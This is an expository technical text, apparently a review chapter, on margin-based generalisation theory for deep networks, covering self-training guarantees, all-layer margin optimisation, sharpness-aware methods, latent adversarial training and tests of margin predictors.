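In self-training, an existing classifier labels new examples, and a second network learns from these pseudolabels. Many methods also require the second network to give the same label to altered versions of an input, such as cropped or slightly recoloured copies of a photograph. This often makes the second network more accurate than the original classifier, even though it is trained without the true labels.

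In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2022) prove that this can happen for deep networks under two assumptions about the data. B(x) is the set of all inputs within a small distance r of some augmented version of x. Two examples are neighbours if their sets overlap. The inconsistency rate of a classifier G is the share of examples x for which G gives some input in B(x) a different label from x.

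The first assumption, expansion, is that if a group of examples from one class makes up at most a fraction a of that class, the group and its neighbours together make up at least c times that group's fraction, or the whole class if that is smaller, where c > 1. For learning from unlabelled data alone, a is set to 1/2. The second assumption, separation, is that the true label changes within B(x) for less than a fraction μ of examples x.

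Expansion turns consistency into accuracy. Take one class, and let R be its inconsistency rate under G. Let V be the share of the class that G labels wrongly but consistently. Any neighbour of such an example shares an altered version with it, and G gives that version the wrong label. If the neighbour is in the same class, G must either mislabel it consistently too or treat it inconsistently. The neighbours therefore make up at most V + R of the class. By expansion, they make up at least cV, so V is at most R / (c − 1). Adding the inconsistent examples that G also gets wrong gives

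error in the class ≤ R · c / (c − 1)

as long as V is at most a half and R is less than a half. With c = 3 and R = 2%, the error is at most 3%. If c is only 1.1, the limit rises to 22%, so the guarantee depends heavily on how well connected each class is.

The condition on V is necessary because a classifier that gives every input the same label is perfectly consistent. With only unlabelled data, Wei and colleagues require the classifier to assign enough examples to each label, and they recover the true classes only up to a renaming. Separation ensures that the true labelling has an inconsistency rate below μ, so requiring consistency doesn't rule it out.

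Pseudolabels from the first classifier show which label belongs to which class. Suppose this classifier mislabels 10% of a class and c is 4. By the inequality above, a network that copies all the pseudolabels has an inconsistency rate of at least 7.5% in that class. The true labels disagree with 10% of the pseudolabels but have almost no inconsistency if μ is small. A training objective that weights inconsistency more than 4/3 times as heavily as disagreement therefore gives the true labels a lower loss than an exact copy of the pseudolabels. Wei and colleagues prove the stronger result that the best classifier under their objective is accurate.

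All these statements concern the inconsistency rate on the whole population, whereas training uses a finite sample. Wei and colleagues rely on an existing generalisation bound for this step. The all-layer margin provides one if we replace the missing label with the network's own prediction:

m_con(x) = min m(x′, G(x)), over all x′ in B(x)

The value of m_con is positive exactly when the network gives every altered version the same label as x. The proof still holds if changing the weights changes the label G(x). Because m at x is zero for every label except G(x), m_con is the largest value of m_adv over all possible labels. Each of those values changes by at most D, so the largest does too.

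If the network is consistent on all n unlabelled examples and meets the conditions above in every class, combining the two inequalities gives

test error ≲ ( c / (c − 1) ) · ( (C₁ + … + C_k) / √n ) · √( mean of 1/m_con² ) · log² n

without any true labels in the formula. Wei and colleagues express their result as the number of unlabelled examples required, which is polynomial in the margin and Lipschitz constants. Earlier guarantees for methods that effectively reconstruct the data distribution needed a number exponential in the dimension of the input. The new guarantee has the same practical weakness as the supervised one, since the margin term is likely to be vacuous for a large network. Training with a few random augmentations per image also understates the inconsistency rate, for the same reason that attacks understate robust error.

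Expansion is hard to check because it concerns the whole population. It fails on any realistic training set because the images are too far apart to be neighbours. Wei and colleagues therefore used BigGAN, a network that generates photo-like images, because they could search everything it can produce. For typical misclassified images, they found correctly classified images much closer than the nearest ones in a training set of 100,000. This supports the expansion assumption for generated images, but real photographs may be less well connected.

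### Giving rare classes more weight

If a class makes up 1% of the data, a classifier can get all of it wrong and still be 99% accurate. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (Rangwani, 2024) addresses this with cost-sensitive self-training, which is designed for measures such as worst-case recall, the accuracy on the class where the classifier does worst. Worst-case recall isn't a simple average over examples, so the method penalizes some errors more than others and weights the consistency requirement to match.

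The argument from expansion extends easily to costs that depend on the true class, because the inequality holds for each class separately. Let p_i be the share of examples in class i, w_i the cost of an error in that class and R_i its inconsistency rate. Then

Σᵢ w_i · p_i · (error in class i) ≤ ( c / (c − 1) ) · Σᵢ w_i · p_i · R_i

under the same assumptions as before. Suppose there are two classes, with shares of 99% and 1%, and the overall inconsistency rate is 0.5%. All of it could come from the rare class, where the rate would then be 50%, too high for the guarantee to apply. Weighting each class by 1/(2p_i) gives both classes equal importance and raises the measured rate to 25%, which makes the problem visible.

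The right weights for worst-case recall depend on which class currently has the lowest recall, so Rangwani uses performance on a held-out labelled set to guide training. Unlabelled examples are a harder problem because their true classes are unknown. A practical method has to use pseudolabels to weight them, and these may be least reliable for the rare classes that the weights are meant to help.

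## Training a network to have a larger margin

The bounds on test error are a reason to train networks to have a larger all-layer margin m. Computing m exactly would mean solving a hard optimisation problem for every training example, so Wei and Ma use a substitute that takes less computation. Their algorithm, all-layer margin optimisation (AMO), perturbs the hidden layers in the direction that raises the loss, then trains the weights with those perturbations in place. It resembles adversarial training, which perturbs the input instead.

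### From the margin to a training objective

The margin m is the size of the smallest perturbation δ that causes an error. Whether an error occurs is all or nothing, which gives gradient methods nothing to follow. AMO therefore uses the cross-entropy loss ℓ, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. It also replaces the search for the smallest δ with a penalty on size:

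G(δ) = ℓ(F(x, δ), y) − λ‖δ‖²

This is the Lagrange multiplier method, with λ setting the penalty for a larger perturbation. If some δ makes G large, a small perturbation can make the network's prediction much worse, so m is probably small. Training adjusts the weights to lower the maximum of G over δ, averaged over the training examples.

Lowering this maximum requires its gradient with respect to the weights. By Danskin's theorem, it is enough to find the worst δ, hold it fixed and take the gradient of G there. A small change to the weights also moves the worst δ, but G is flat in δ at its maximum, so this movement has no first-order effect on the maximum value.

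The derivation is only a heuristic because G may have no maximum. With three scalar layers, the output contains the product of three perturbations, so the loss can grow with the cube of their size while the penalty grows only with the square. G can then grow without bound, whatever λ is. In practice, one runs gradient ascent from zero to look for a nearby local maximum.

### The algorithm

For each batch of training examples, AMO does the following:

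1. Set δ to zero at every perturbed layer, separately for each example.
2. Run the network with δ in place and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to δ.
3. Replace δ with (1 − ηλ)δ plus η times this gradient, where η is a step size. Repeat steps 2 and 3 as often as desired.
4. Run the network with the final δ and compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights.
5. Update the weights with this gradient, plus weight decay or any other regulariser.

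In their main experiments, Wei and Ma took one ascent step with η = 0.01. They trained WideResNets, image classifiers made of residual blocks with many channels, and perturbed the outputs of the convolutional layers inside the blocks. Taking more ascent steps made little difference to the results.

With a single step, λ has no effect, because δ starts at zero and there is nothing to shrink. The perturbation is just 0.01 times the gradient, which we can call g. The step size takes over the role of λ: if the loss were linear in δ, G would peak at δ = g/(2λ), so a step of 0.01 gives the exact answer for λ = 50. To first order, the weight update then follows the gradient of

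ℓ + 0.005 · ‖g‖²

One-step AMO is therefore close to ordinary training with a penalty on how steeply the loss rises when the layers are perturbed.

The perturbations can be tiny compared with m. Suppose a network has two scalar layers with weights 0.5 and 1.4, input 1 and loss log(1 + e^(−output)). The output is 0.7, and the gradient at each layer is about −0.23 on the scale the code uses. One step sets each δ to −0.0023, which lowers the output from 0.700 to 0.697. Flipping the prediction would take a δ of −1 at one of the layers. In this example, AMO measures the slope of the loss near the unperturbed network, using perturbations far too small to cause an error.

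Unlike the theory, the code scales each perturbation by the length of the layer's own output. This is a sensible choice for training because a δ of length 0.1 then always moves a layer's output by a tenth of that output's length.

However, the proof of the error bound does not work with the scale used in the code. On that scale, a single scalar layer with input 1 has a margin of 1 for any positive weight and 0 for any negative weight, so an arbitrarily small weight change can move the margin by 1. The proof needs small weight changes to have small effects. It also needs a perturbation after every layer with learned weights, but a WideResNet's first convolution and final linear layer lie outside the residual blocks. The theorem motivates AMO but does not cover the quantity that AMO trains.

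One-step AMO takes about twice as much computation as standard training because each weight update needs two forward and backward passes instead of one. An earlier method ran adversarial training for each layer, which *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) describes as very time-consuming. AMO avoids that extra time because a single backward pass gives the gradients for all layers. However, it uses more memory because every example needs its own perturbations. In WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 layers and ten times the standard width, the convolutional outputs inside the blocks total about 2.3 million numbers per image.

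### Results on clean images

Wei and Ma's experiments date from 2019 to 2021, so they measure the effect of adding AMO to the baselines of that time. The table gives validation error in per cent. Augmentation means training on altered copies of the images, such as shifted or mirrored ones.

| Data and setting | WideResNet-16-10, standard | WideResNet-16-10, AMO | WideResNet-28-10, standard | WideResNet-28-10, AMO |
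|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4.15 | 3.42 | 3.82 | 3.00 |
| CIFAR-10, no augmentation | 9.59 | 6.74 | 8.28 | 6.47 |
| CIFAR-10, 20% random labels | 9.43 | 6.72 | 8.17 | 6.01 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.12 | 19.14 | 18.85 | 17.78 |
| CIFAR-100, no augmentation | 31.94 | 26.09 | 30.04 | 24.67 |

AMO had the lower error in all ten comparisons. With the usual augmentation, it removed about 20% of WideResNet-28-10's errors on CIFAR-10 but only about 6% on CIFAR-100. The gains in percentage points were larger without augmentation or with random labels, where a network can overfit more easily. AMO also lowered the CIFAR-10 error of a 19-layer VGG network, which has no residual connections, from 5.66% to 5.06%.

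Dropout, which sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training, also perturbs hidden layers. After tuning, it reached 3.52% error on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet-28-10, improving on standard training by a little over a third as much as AMO did. On CIFAR-100 it reached 18.77%, hardly better than standard training. Wei and Ma conclude that worst-case perturbations help more than random ones. But the comparison doesn't isolate that difference, because setting an activation to zero is a different kind of change from shifting it slightly. A better control would add random perturbations of the same length as AMO's.

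Each figure in the table is the lowest validation error reached during a single training run. Choosing the lowest point favours a method whose error fluctuates more, and a single run doesn't show how much the results vary between random starts. The CIFAR-10 improvement on WideResNet-28-10 is unlikely to be due to the choice of validation images. If the validation set has the usual 10,000 images, the 0.82-point improvement is 82 images, roughly three times the standard error of the difference between two independent measurements. The consistent direction of the results also makes luck an unlikely explanation, but the sizes of the gains are uncertain.

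### Did the margin grow?

Wei and Ma don't report m before and after training, so their experiments don't establish that a larger margin caused the gains. AMO might help without making m much larger, either because it penalises steep losses or because it adds a useful disturbance to training.

The one-step penalty can fall while m stays the same. In the scalar chain with weights 2 and 3, the gradient at each layer has size about 0.015 on the code's scale. Raising the second weight to 30 makes the network far more confident and reduces this gradient to about 5 × 10⁻²⁵. The penalty nearly vanishes, but m remains 2 on the theory's scale and 1 on the code's. Weight decay discourages this growth, but a low AMO loss is still poor evidence of a large margin.

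A larger m would not by itself show that AMO lowers the error bound, because the bound depends on the layer complexities divided by m. If AMO raised both by the same factor, the bound would not change. Computing m exactly is infeasible for these networks, but the first-order estimate from output margins, layer lengths and Jacobians would have been a reasonable check.

*Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) compared small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and SVHN without noise, with noise on the input, and with noise on all layers. Noise on all layers shrank the Jacobian with respect to the input the most. This makes it more plausible that perturbing hidden layers reduces sensitivity, although the paper tested random noise rather than AMO and measured sensitivity to input changes rather than m.

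No independent group appears to have replicated AMO's results. Wei and Ma used AMO again with colleagues in work on self-training. They tested it on domain adaptation, in which a network learns from labelled images of one kind and unlabelled images of another. Their method already trained on pseudolabels and penalised changes in prediction under small worst-case changes to the input. Adding AMO to that penalty raised accuracy on all six tasks, by between 0.3 and 2.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on road signs, from 90.5% to 93.0%. In adapting from plain to coloured handwritten digits, AMO added 1.6 points, compared with 19.1 for the input penalty itself.

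Other researchers have reused the theory more than the algorithm. *CAT* (2020), which proposes customising adversarial training to each example, adapts Wei and Ma's theorem to a "bilateral" margin, defined by perturbing only the input and the output. This simplifies the margin by treating the hidden layers as one block. However, a single complexity term must then account for a whole deep network, so the bound loses the layer-by-layer sum that made the original theorem attractive.

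### Robust AMO

Robust AMO adds the hidden perturbations δ to ordinary adversarial training. For each batch, PGD takes ten steps to find a damaging input change of at most 8/255 per pixel value. Each step also updates δ. The same backward pass gives the gradients for both the input and δ, so robust AMO adds little computation.

The penalty λ matters here because δ is no longer zero after the first step. Wei and Ma use a step size of 0.0064 and shrink δ by a factor of 0.92 at each step, which corresponds to λ = 12.5. In the final δ, the first gradient has slightly less than half the weight of the last.

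On CIFAR-10, under a stronger attack of 50 PGD steps with ten random restarts, error fell from 48.75% to 45.94% for WideResNet-16-10 and from 45.47% to 42.38% for WideResNet-28-10.

The smaller network gives cleaner evidence because both runs used the same batch size, learning rate and weight decay. On the larger network, the perturbations did not fit in memory at the baseline's batch size of 128, so Wei and Ma halved the batch size. After tuning, they also changed the learning rate and lowered the weight decay from 0.0005 to 0.0002. These changes could account for some of the 3.09-point gain.

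Wei and Ma give the learning rate as 0.707, which is probably a misprint for 0.0707, so anyone repeating the experiment should check it. They say they chose the rate to keep the covariance of the gradient updates the same after halving the batch size, and that rule would divide the baseline rate of 0.1 by √2.

### Perturbing the weights instead

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret, Kleiner and colleagues published in 2021, perturbs the weights instead of the activations. It minimises the worst loss within a distance ρ of the current weights W:

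min over W of max over ‖ν‖ ≤ ρ of L(W + ν)

where L is the average loss. As Tsai and colleagues explain, SAM does not solve the inner problem exactly but treats the loss as linear. It computes the batch gradient, moves the weights a distance ρ in that direction, computes a second gradient there, and applies this second gradient to the original weights. Like one-step AMO, it therefore needs about twice the computation of standard training.

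AMO behaves like a version of SAM that chooses a different weight perturbation for each example. In a fully connected network with the theory's scaling, the gradient of one example's loss with respect to δ has the same length as its gradient with respect to the weights. To first order, AMO penalises the average squared length of these separate gradients, whereas SAM penalises the length of their average. If two examples have gradients of 1 and −1 with respect to a single weight, the average is zero and so is SAM's penalty, but AMO still penalises both examples.

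Using one perturbation for the whole batch saves memory, since it has only as many entries as there are weights. But the perturbation then varies with the examples in the batch. *VASSO* (2025) reduces this variation and reports improvements over SAM on vision and language tasks.

Recent work also tries to reduce SAM's overhead. *Temperon* (2026) claims to match the quality of full-time SAM in a third less wall-clock time. If full-time SAM doubles training time, Temperon would still take about a third longer than ordinary training. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries to reduce the overhead by applying SAM sparsely across layers, whereas AMO uses all of them. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) addresses a different problem, claiming that this kind of pretraining helps a model retain what it has learned when it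 is trained further.

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) combines weight perturbations with adversarial training. As *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) describes, AWP first attacks the inputs, then takes one or more steps on the weights to raise the loss on those attacked inputs. It computes the training gradient at the perturbed weights and applies it to the original ones. Its objective is the same as SAM's, except that it uses the loss on attacked inputs instead of the clean loss and limits each layer's weight perturbation separately. *SAFE* (2026), which applies AWP to brain–computer interfaces, sets this limit to a fixed fraction of the norm of the layer's weights.

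The proportional limit removes an arbitrary effect of how the weights are scaled. If each weight may change by 1%, the output of a chain with weights 2 and 3 can fall to 1.98 × 2.97, or about 5.88. A chain with weights 4 and 1.5 computes the same function and has the same lowest output. A single distance limit for all the weights, as in SAM, would give the two chains different lowest outputs.

Adversarial training already takes a lot of computation, and AWP adds little to it. With ten attack steps, a normal update needs eleven forward and backward passes, and one weight step adds a twelfth, or about 9% more. *GRAPE* (2026) credits AWP with reducing robust overfitting by leading training towards flatter solutions.

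Measured robustness depends on the attack used. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested a WideResNet-28-10 trained with AWP, which classified 88.25% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 8/255, its accuracy ranged from 60.04% to 63.18%, depending on the attack. This range of about three points is as large as robust AMO's gain on the same architecture, so robust AMO needs testing against a wider set of attacks to establish its advantage.

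### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is closer to AMO because it perturbs hidden activations, and researchers have applied it to large language models. It searches for a bounded change to a hidden layer's output that produces unwanted behaviour, then trains the weights so that the model behaves well despite the change. The motivation is that hidden layers represent high-level concepts more abstractly than the input does. According to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), training at this level can therefore have more lasting effects than training against altered inputs. In that work, the perturbations push the model towards agreeing with undesirable personality statements, and the model learns to resist.

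*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives a full set of LAT settings for defending against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content it should refuse. Each training example has a prompt, a harmful answer and a harmless answer. The perturbation makes the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely, and training does the reverse. The perturbations act on the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input text) and the model's activations at layers 8, 16 and 24. Their Euclidean length must stay below 6.

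This version of LAT limits the size of the perturbation to the same value whatever the size of the activations, whereas AMO penalises that size and scales the perturbation to the activations. LAT is designed to suppress particular behaviours, and AMO to reduce classification error on new examples. Wei and Ma's theorem therefore gives no guarantee for LAT.

Most of the extra computation goes into searching for perturbations. In these settings, each round takes 16 steps to find the perturbation and then 4 to train the model, about five times as many gradient computations as the training steps alone. To save memory, the method trains only low-rank updates, which are small additions to the weight matrices. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) combines low-rank updates with a surrogate for the attack that takes less compute, and claims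 a better balance between robustness and training compute than full-parameter adversarial training.

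## Testing whether the margin predicts generalisation

Wei and Ma's theorem bounds test error in terms of the ratio of the layer complexities to the all-layer margin m. For realistic networks the bound exceeds 100%, but the ratio would still be informative if networks with a smaller ratio made fewer mistakes on new data. Only experiments can show whether they do. Researchers have run many such experiments on other margins, with mixed results, but apparently none on m.

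### How to test a predictor

The basic test is to train many networks that differ in known ways, such as depth, learning rate or the share of corrupted labels, and compute each network's margin on its training data. The next step is to check whether the margins correctly rank the networks by test error or by generalisation gap (test error minus training error). These two rankings are the same if every network fits its training data perfectly. Otherwise they can differ greatly. For example, an untrained network has a high test error but a gap close to zero, because it does equally badly on training and test examples.

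Kendall's rank correlation compares the networks in pairs. It is the share of pairs that the margin ranks correctly minus the share it ranks incorrectly, so it runs from −1 to 1. A high value can mislead when the networks differ in architecture, as with these six invented networks:

| Depth | Learning rate | Margin | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | low | 0.1 | 20% |
| 4 | high | 0.2 | 21% |
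| 8 | low | 0.3 | 15% |
| 8 | high | 0.4 | 16% |
| 12 | low | 0.5 | 10% |
| 12 | high | 0.6 | 11% |

A larger margin should mean a smaller generalisation gap, and it does in 12 of the 15 pairs of networks, a correlation of 0.6 between the predicted and actual rankings. But depth alone ranks the same 12 pairs correctly. In the other three pairs, the networks are equally deep, and the one with the larger margin has the larger gap.

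*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* uses two measures that guard against this. The granulated Kendall coefficient is the average of one correlation per setting, each computed among networks that differ only in that setting. In the example, the correlation is 1 for depth and −1 for learning rate, so the coefficient is 0. Conditional mutual information measures how much knowing which of two networks has the larger margin helps to predict which has the larger gap, when some of their settings are already known.

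Training loss is another confounder. With two classes, an output margin of 5 gives a cross-entropy loss of about 0.0067, and a margin of 10 gives about 0.000045. Longer training can therefore double the output margin without changing any predictions. A fair comparison requires stopping every network at the same training loss, or at least checking that the margin predicts more than the loss does.

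### Margins at several layers

In *Predicting the Generalization Gap in Deep Networks with Margin Distributions*, Jiang and colleagues tested the estimated distance to the decision boundary at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers. Hidden-layer distances depend on the scale of the weights, so they divided each layer's distances by the square root of the total variance of its activations. For example, if a layer has two activations with variances 4 and 12, the square root of the total is 4, and a distance of 0.2 becomes 0.05. Doubling the layer's weights doubles both the distance and the square root, so the normalised distance stays at 0.05.

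They summarised each layer's distances with five numbers: the median, the two quartiles, and two limits that mark the ends of the distribution once outliers are excluded. This gives 20 numbers per network. They used a linear regression on the logarithms of these numbers to predict the generalisation gap. They fitted the regression to 90% of the networks, tested it on the other 10%, and repeated this for ten splits.

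Jiang and colleagues report a very strong correlation with the generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and much better predictions than the theoretical bounds available in 2018. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the bounds are meant as upper limits, not estimates. They also find that no single layer is enough to predict the gap well.

This is good evidence that margins contain information about generalisation, but weaker evidence that larger margins are better, because the regression can give any of the 20 numbers a positive or negative coefficient. Since the splits are random, a held-out network also probably shares its architecture and most of its settings with some of the networks used for fitting. And the regression needs networks whose test errors are already known. A test of m would be stricter, because Wei and Ma's theorem fixes the formula in advance.

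*Distribution of Classification Margins* (2021) reports a simpler test that needs no regression. The test compared 100 convolutional networks that differed only in the standard deviation of their initial weights, which ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 and led to different test errors. Networks with lower test error had larger normalised margins, and the area under the curve of sorted margins predicted the networks' relative performance. That area is the average margin multiplied by the number of examples. The result is encouraging, but it can't show whether the average margin would also rank networks that differ in depth or learning rate.

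When more settings vary, the relationship weakens. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* evaluates input and hidden margins on PGDL, a public benchmark of trained networks, and finds that margin size often doesn't correlate strongly with test error. Two networks' average margins can also differ because their training data differ. Mislabelled examples end up with very small margins, while images with added noise affect the average differently.

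The dissertation proposes the constrained margin, which measures the distance to the decision boundary only along directions in which the data vary. The dissertation approximates these directions with principal components, the directions of greatest variation in the training images. The constrained margin generally predicted generalisation better than the other margins, and it outperformed other recent measures on the benchmark. These tests used small images and networks of 2 to 12 layers, so they don't show whether the advantage carries over to large models.

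### Which settings break the prediction

Several of the bounds from earlier sections fail when only one setting changes. According to *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020), every margin bound it reviews grows with the number of layers, most of them exponentially. Most also grow with width, though a few shrink. A 2019 comparison found that margin bounds often move in the opposite direction to the generalisation gap when researchers change the dropout rate, learning rate or type of optimiser.

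The results for training-set size are less consistent. Nagarajan and Kolter found that several margin bounds increase as the training set grows, despite the division by √n. For example, if a network trained on four times as much data has three times the ratio of weight norms to margin, the bound rises by half. But *Generalization bounds for deep learning* also cites a 2020 study by Dziugaite and colleagues in which other norm and margin measures tracked the error well as the amount of data changed.

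These findings don't contradict each other, because they concern different measures. But they show that a measure can work in one setting and fail in another, which is a good reason to report results for each setting separately.

Wei and Ma's bound probably compares networks of different widths poorly. Its usual layer complexity contains the factor √(d log d), where d is the width. Going from 512 to 2,048 units raises this factor from about 57 to 125. The bound is therefore worse for the wider network unless that network's ratio of margin to weight norms is at least 2.2 times as large. Dropping the width factor might give a better empirical predictor, but the theorem would no longer support it.

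### Breiman's dilemma

In 1999 Leo Breiman found a case where larger margins went with worse predictions. He was studying boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into one. AdaBoost, the standard boosting algorithm, often keeps improving on new data after its training error reaches zero, and a popular explanation was that its margins keep growing. Breiman designed an algorithm that produced larger margins than AdaBoost across the whole training set, but its test error was higher.

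Zhu, Huang and Yao found the same problem in deep networks in *Rethinking Breiman's Dilemma in Neural Networks* (2018). They divided the output margin by an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant and tracked this normalised margin during training. In their main experiment, they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 after randomly permuting 10% of the labels, which makes overfitting likely.

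A network with 50 channels per layer and 92,610 parameters began to overfit after about 10 epochs (passes through the training data). Its small margins grew throughout training, but its large margins grew and then started to shrink at about the time the test error started to rise. One could therefore have used the large training margins to decide when to stop training.

A network with 400 channels and about 5.8 million parameters overfitted in a similar way, but both its small and its large margins kept growing. Someone watching only the training margins would have concluded that the network was still improving.

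When the method fails depends on how hard the dataset is to fit as well as on the number of parameters. The 400-channel network's large margins did shrink on CIFAR-100, which is harder to fit. The margins of a residual network with 11 million parameters grew steadily on CIFAR-100 but not on Mini-ImageNet, which is harder still. Zhu and colleagues conclude that training margins are informative only when the network can't easily enlarge all of them at once.

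Their bound explains why. For any threshold γ, it has roughly the form

test error ≲ (share of training examples with normalised margin below γ) + C / γ

where C measures the richness of the class of networks with Lipschitz constant at most 1. C depends on the architecture and stays the same throughout training, so changes in the first term might track the test error. But a wide architecture has a large C. The second term then dominates the bound, and the test error can rise while the first term falls.

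The successful predictions also relied on test data to set the threshold. Zhu and colleagues chose 9.8 because the share of margins below it had a high rank correlation with the test error. Someone without test data would have to choose the threshold another way. Zhu and colleagues also propose using a fixed percentile of the margins, which is easier to choose. In the 400-channel network, the 95th percentile correctly identified two separate low points of the test error. In a residual network on CIFAR-10, it also identified both low points but ranked them in the wrong order, because the margins were larger at the one with the higher test error.

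A better estimate of the Lipschitz constant made the method work for somewhat larger networks, but it failed again beyond that. The simple estimate used in most of these experiments was around 10¹⁷ for 100 channels and 10²¹ for 900, while the power method gave about 10³ for both. The size of the estimate doesn't matter within one training run, since a constant factor leaves the order of the epochs unchanged. But the more accurate estimate grew faster during training, which made the normalised large margins more likely to shrink when overfitting began.

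Breiman's dilemma does not contradict Wei and Ma's theorem, because the theorem depends on the layer complexities as well as m, and because Zhu and colleagues measured a different margin. Their experiments are still a warning against using m alone as a predictor, or assuming that a training algorithm reduces test error whenever it raises m.

### Evidence from sharpness

For a fully connected network, m is the length of the smallest weight change that flips a prediction. Sharpness is how quickly the loss rises when the weights change, so studies of sharpness are the closest available evidence on m.

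That evidence, which Zhang, Sun and Liu (2025) review in *Rényi Sharpness*, has become less favourable over time. In 2016 Keskar and colleagues linked sharper solutions to the worse generalisation of networks trained with large batches. In 2019 Jiang and colleagues found in a large comparison that flatness measures correlated better with generalisation than weight norms or margins did. But in 2023 Andriushchenko and colleagues found that the correlation may be weak for modern architectures, and Wen and colleagues showed that some of the flattest networks generalise badly.

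Part of the problem is scale, since rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make it much sharper without changing its outputs. Zhang and colleagues propose a measure that this kind of rescaling doesn't affect. It starts from the Hessian of one layer, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's weights. At a minimum of the loss, each eigenvalue of this matrix gives the curvature in one direction. They divide the eigenvalues by their sum to get numbers p₁, …, p_n, and define the Rényi sharpness as

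−(1 / (1 − a)) · log( p₁^a + … + p_n^a )

for a chosen order a other than 1. The value is lowest when all the eigenvalues are equal. With a = 2, the eigenvalues (1, 1, 1, 1) give −1.39, while (97, 1, 1, 1) give −0.06.

Zhang and colleagues report that the measure correlates strongly and consistently with generalisation in a range of settings. They also derive two bounds from it and train with a variant that performs about as well as the best versions of SAM. Independent comparisons would make the result more convincing, since earlier sharpness measures also looked promising at first.

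Even if the correlation holds up, it is weak evidence about m. Rényi sharpness measures how unevenly the curvature is spread over directions and ignores its overall size, which the all-layer margin depends on. The eigenvalues (100, 100, 100, 100) give the same −1.39 as (1, 1, 1, 1), although an equal weight change raises the loss 100 times as much for the first set.

### The missing test of the all-layer margin

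No published study appears to have measured m across a set of networks and compared it with their test errors. The AMO experiments don't provide this comparison, because Wei and Ma didn't report margins.

A test would first need an estimate of m. The simplest is the first-order estimate from output margins and Jacobians, but it can shrink with depth even when m does not. In a chain of k scalar layers with weight 2 and input 1, m is always 2, but the estimate is 2/√k, which falls from 0.63 with ten layers to 0.32 with forty. Researchers could therefore conclude that deeper networks have smaller margins when only the estimate has changed. Comparing networks of equal depth avoids this. One could also search for perturbations that flip the prediction, which gives an upper bound on m, and check that both estimates rank the networks in the same order.

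The choice of training examples matters too, because the theorem uses the mean of 1/m², which a few small margins can dominate. If m is 0.5 on 999 examples and 0.01 on one, that one example raises the mean from 4 to about 14 and makes the bound almost twice as large. A small random sample of the training set could easily miss it or give it too much weight. Counting examples with very small margins as training errors, as the proof allows, would make the measurement more stable.

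The study should test the full ratio of layer complexities to m as well as m on its own. If the ratio predicts test error but m doesn't, that would support the theorem and show why a larger margin is not enough. If weight norms alone predict test error equally well, the margin adds nothing to the prediction. AMO is designed to change the margin directly, so the study could use it to check whether the networks whose ratio falls most also have the largest drop in test error.

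### Does robustness improve accuracy on clean data?

A large m gives a certified radius, provided the first layer doesn't stretch its input too much, and it gives a bound on test error if the layer complexities are small. But a large robust radius doesn't imply a large m. The earlier classifier with weight 0.001 has a robust radius of 1 and an m of only 0.001. The theory therefore doesn't imply that robust networks generalise better, and adversarial training can enlarge the robust radius while leaving the bound on clean test error unchanged or making it worse.

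A network's clean error can't exceed its robust error, because an attacker may leave the input unaltered. Good networks on CIFAR-10 have a robust error of around 40%, so this limit is too weak to be of interest.

Wei and Ma cite *Robustness may be at odds with accuracy* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2018) and *Adversarial training can hurt generalization* (Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) as negative results on robust generalisation. Xiao and colleagues' experiments agree with these results, since adversarial training more than doubled their VGG network's clean test error.

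Robustness and accuracy can conflict however much training data there is. Suppose each input has two features. The first is 3 times the label (+1 or −1) in 90% of examples and −3 times the label in the rest. The second is always 0.1 times the label. A classifier that uses the sign of the second feature classifies every clean example correctly, but an input change slightly longer than 0.1 can flip any of its predictions. A classifier that uses the sign of the first feature gets 10% of clean examples wrong, but no change shorter than 3 can flip its predictions.

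Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 0.25. The inputs (3, 0.1) and (3, −0.1) have different labels but are only 0.2 apart, so the attacker can turn either into the other. This makes the second feature useless, so no classifier can have a robust error below 10%. The classifier that uses the first feature achieves this minimum, so choosing the most robust classifier raises the clean error from zero to 10%.

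The all-layer margin also favours the first feature here. For weight vectors of length 1, m is about 1 for the robust classifier on the examples it gets right, and only 0.033 for the accurate classifier on every example. If we set the complexity to 1 and ignore logarithms and hidden constants, the bound is 30/√n for the accurate classifier and about 0.15 + 1/√n for the robust one, where 0.15 is its training error. The theorem therefore gives the less accurate classifier the better guarantee until n reaches about 37,000.

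Adversarial examples can also improve accuracy on clean images. Wei and Ma cite a 2019 paper by Xie and colleagues, *Adversarial examples improve image recognition*, which achieved this by using them as data augmentation. This is compatible with the negative results because the outcome can depend on the size of the attack and on how training uses the adversarial examples. In the two-feature example, an attacker limited to changes of 0.05 can't flip the second feature, so the accurate classifier is also perfectly robust.

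Adversarial training with small attacks can even help when training data are scarce. Suppose the inputs in the example also contain 1,000 features that are +0.02 or −0.02 at random, and that there are only ten training examples. Each random feature has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten labels, so we expect about one to do so. A classifier that relies on this feature makes no training errors but gets half of all new examples wrong. Adversarial training rules this classifier out, because an attack of length 0.05 can flip the random feature. The same attack is too small to flip the reliable feature, which has a value of 0.1.

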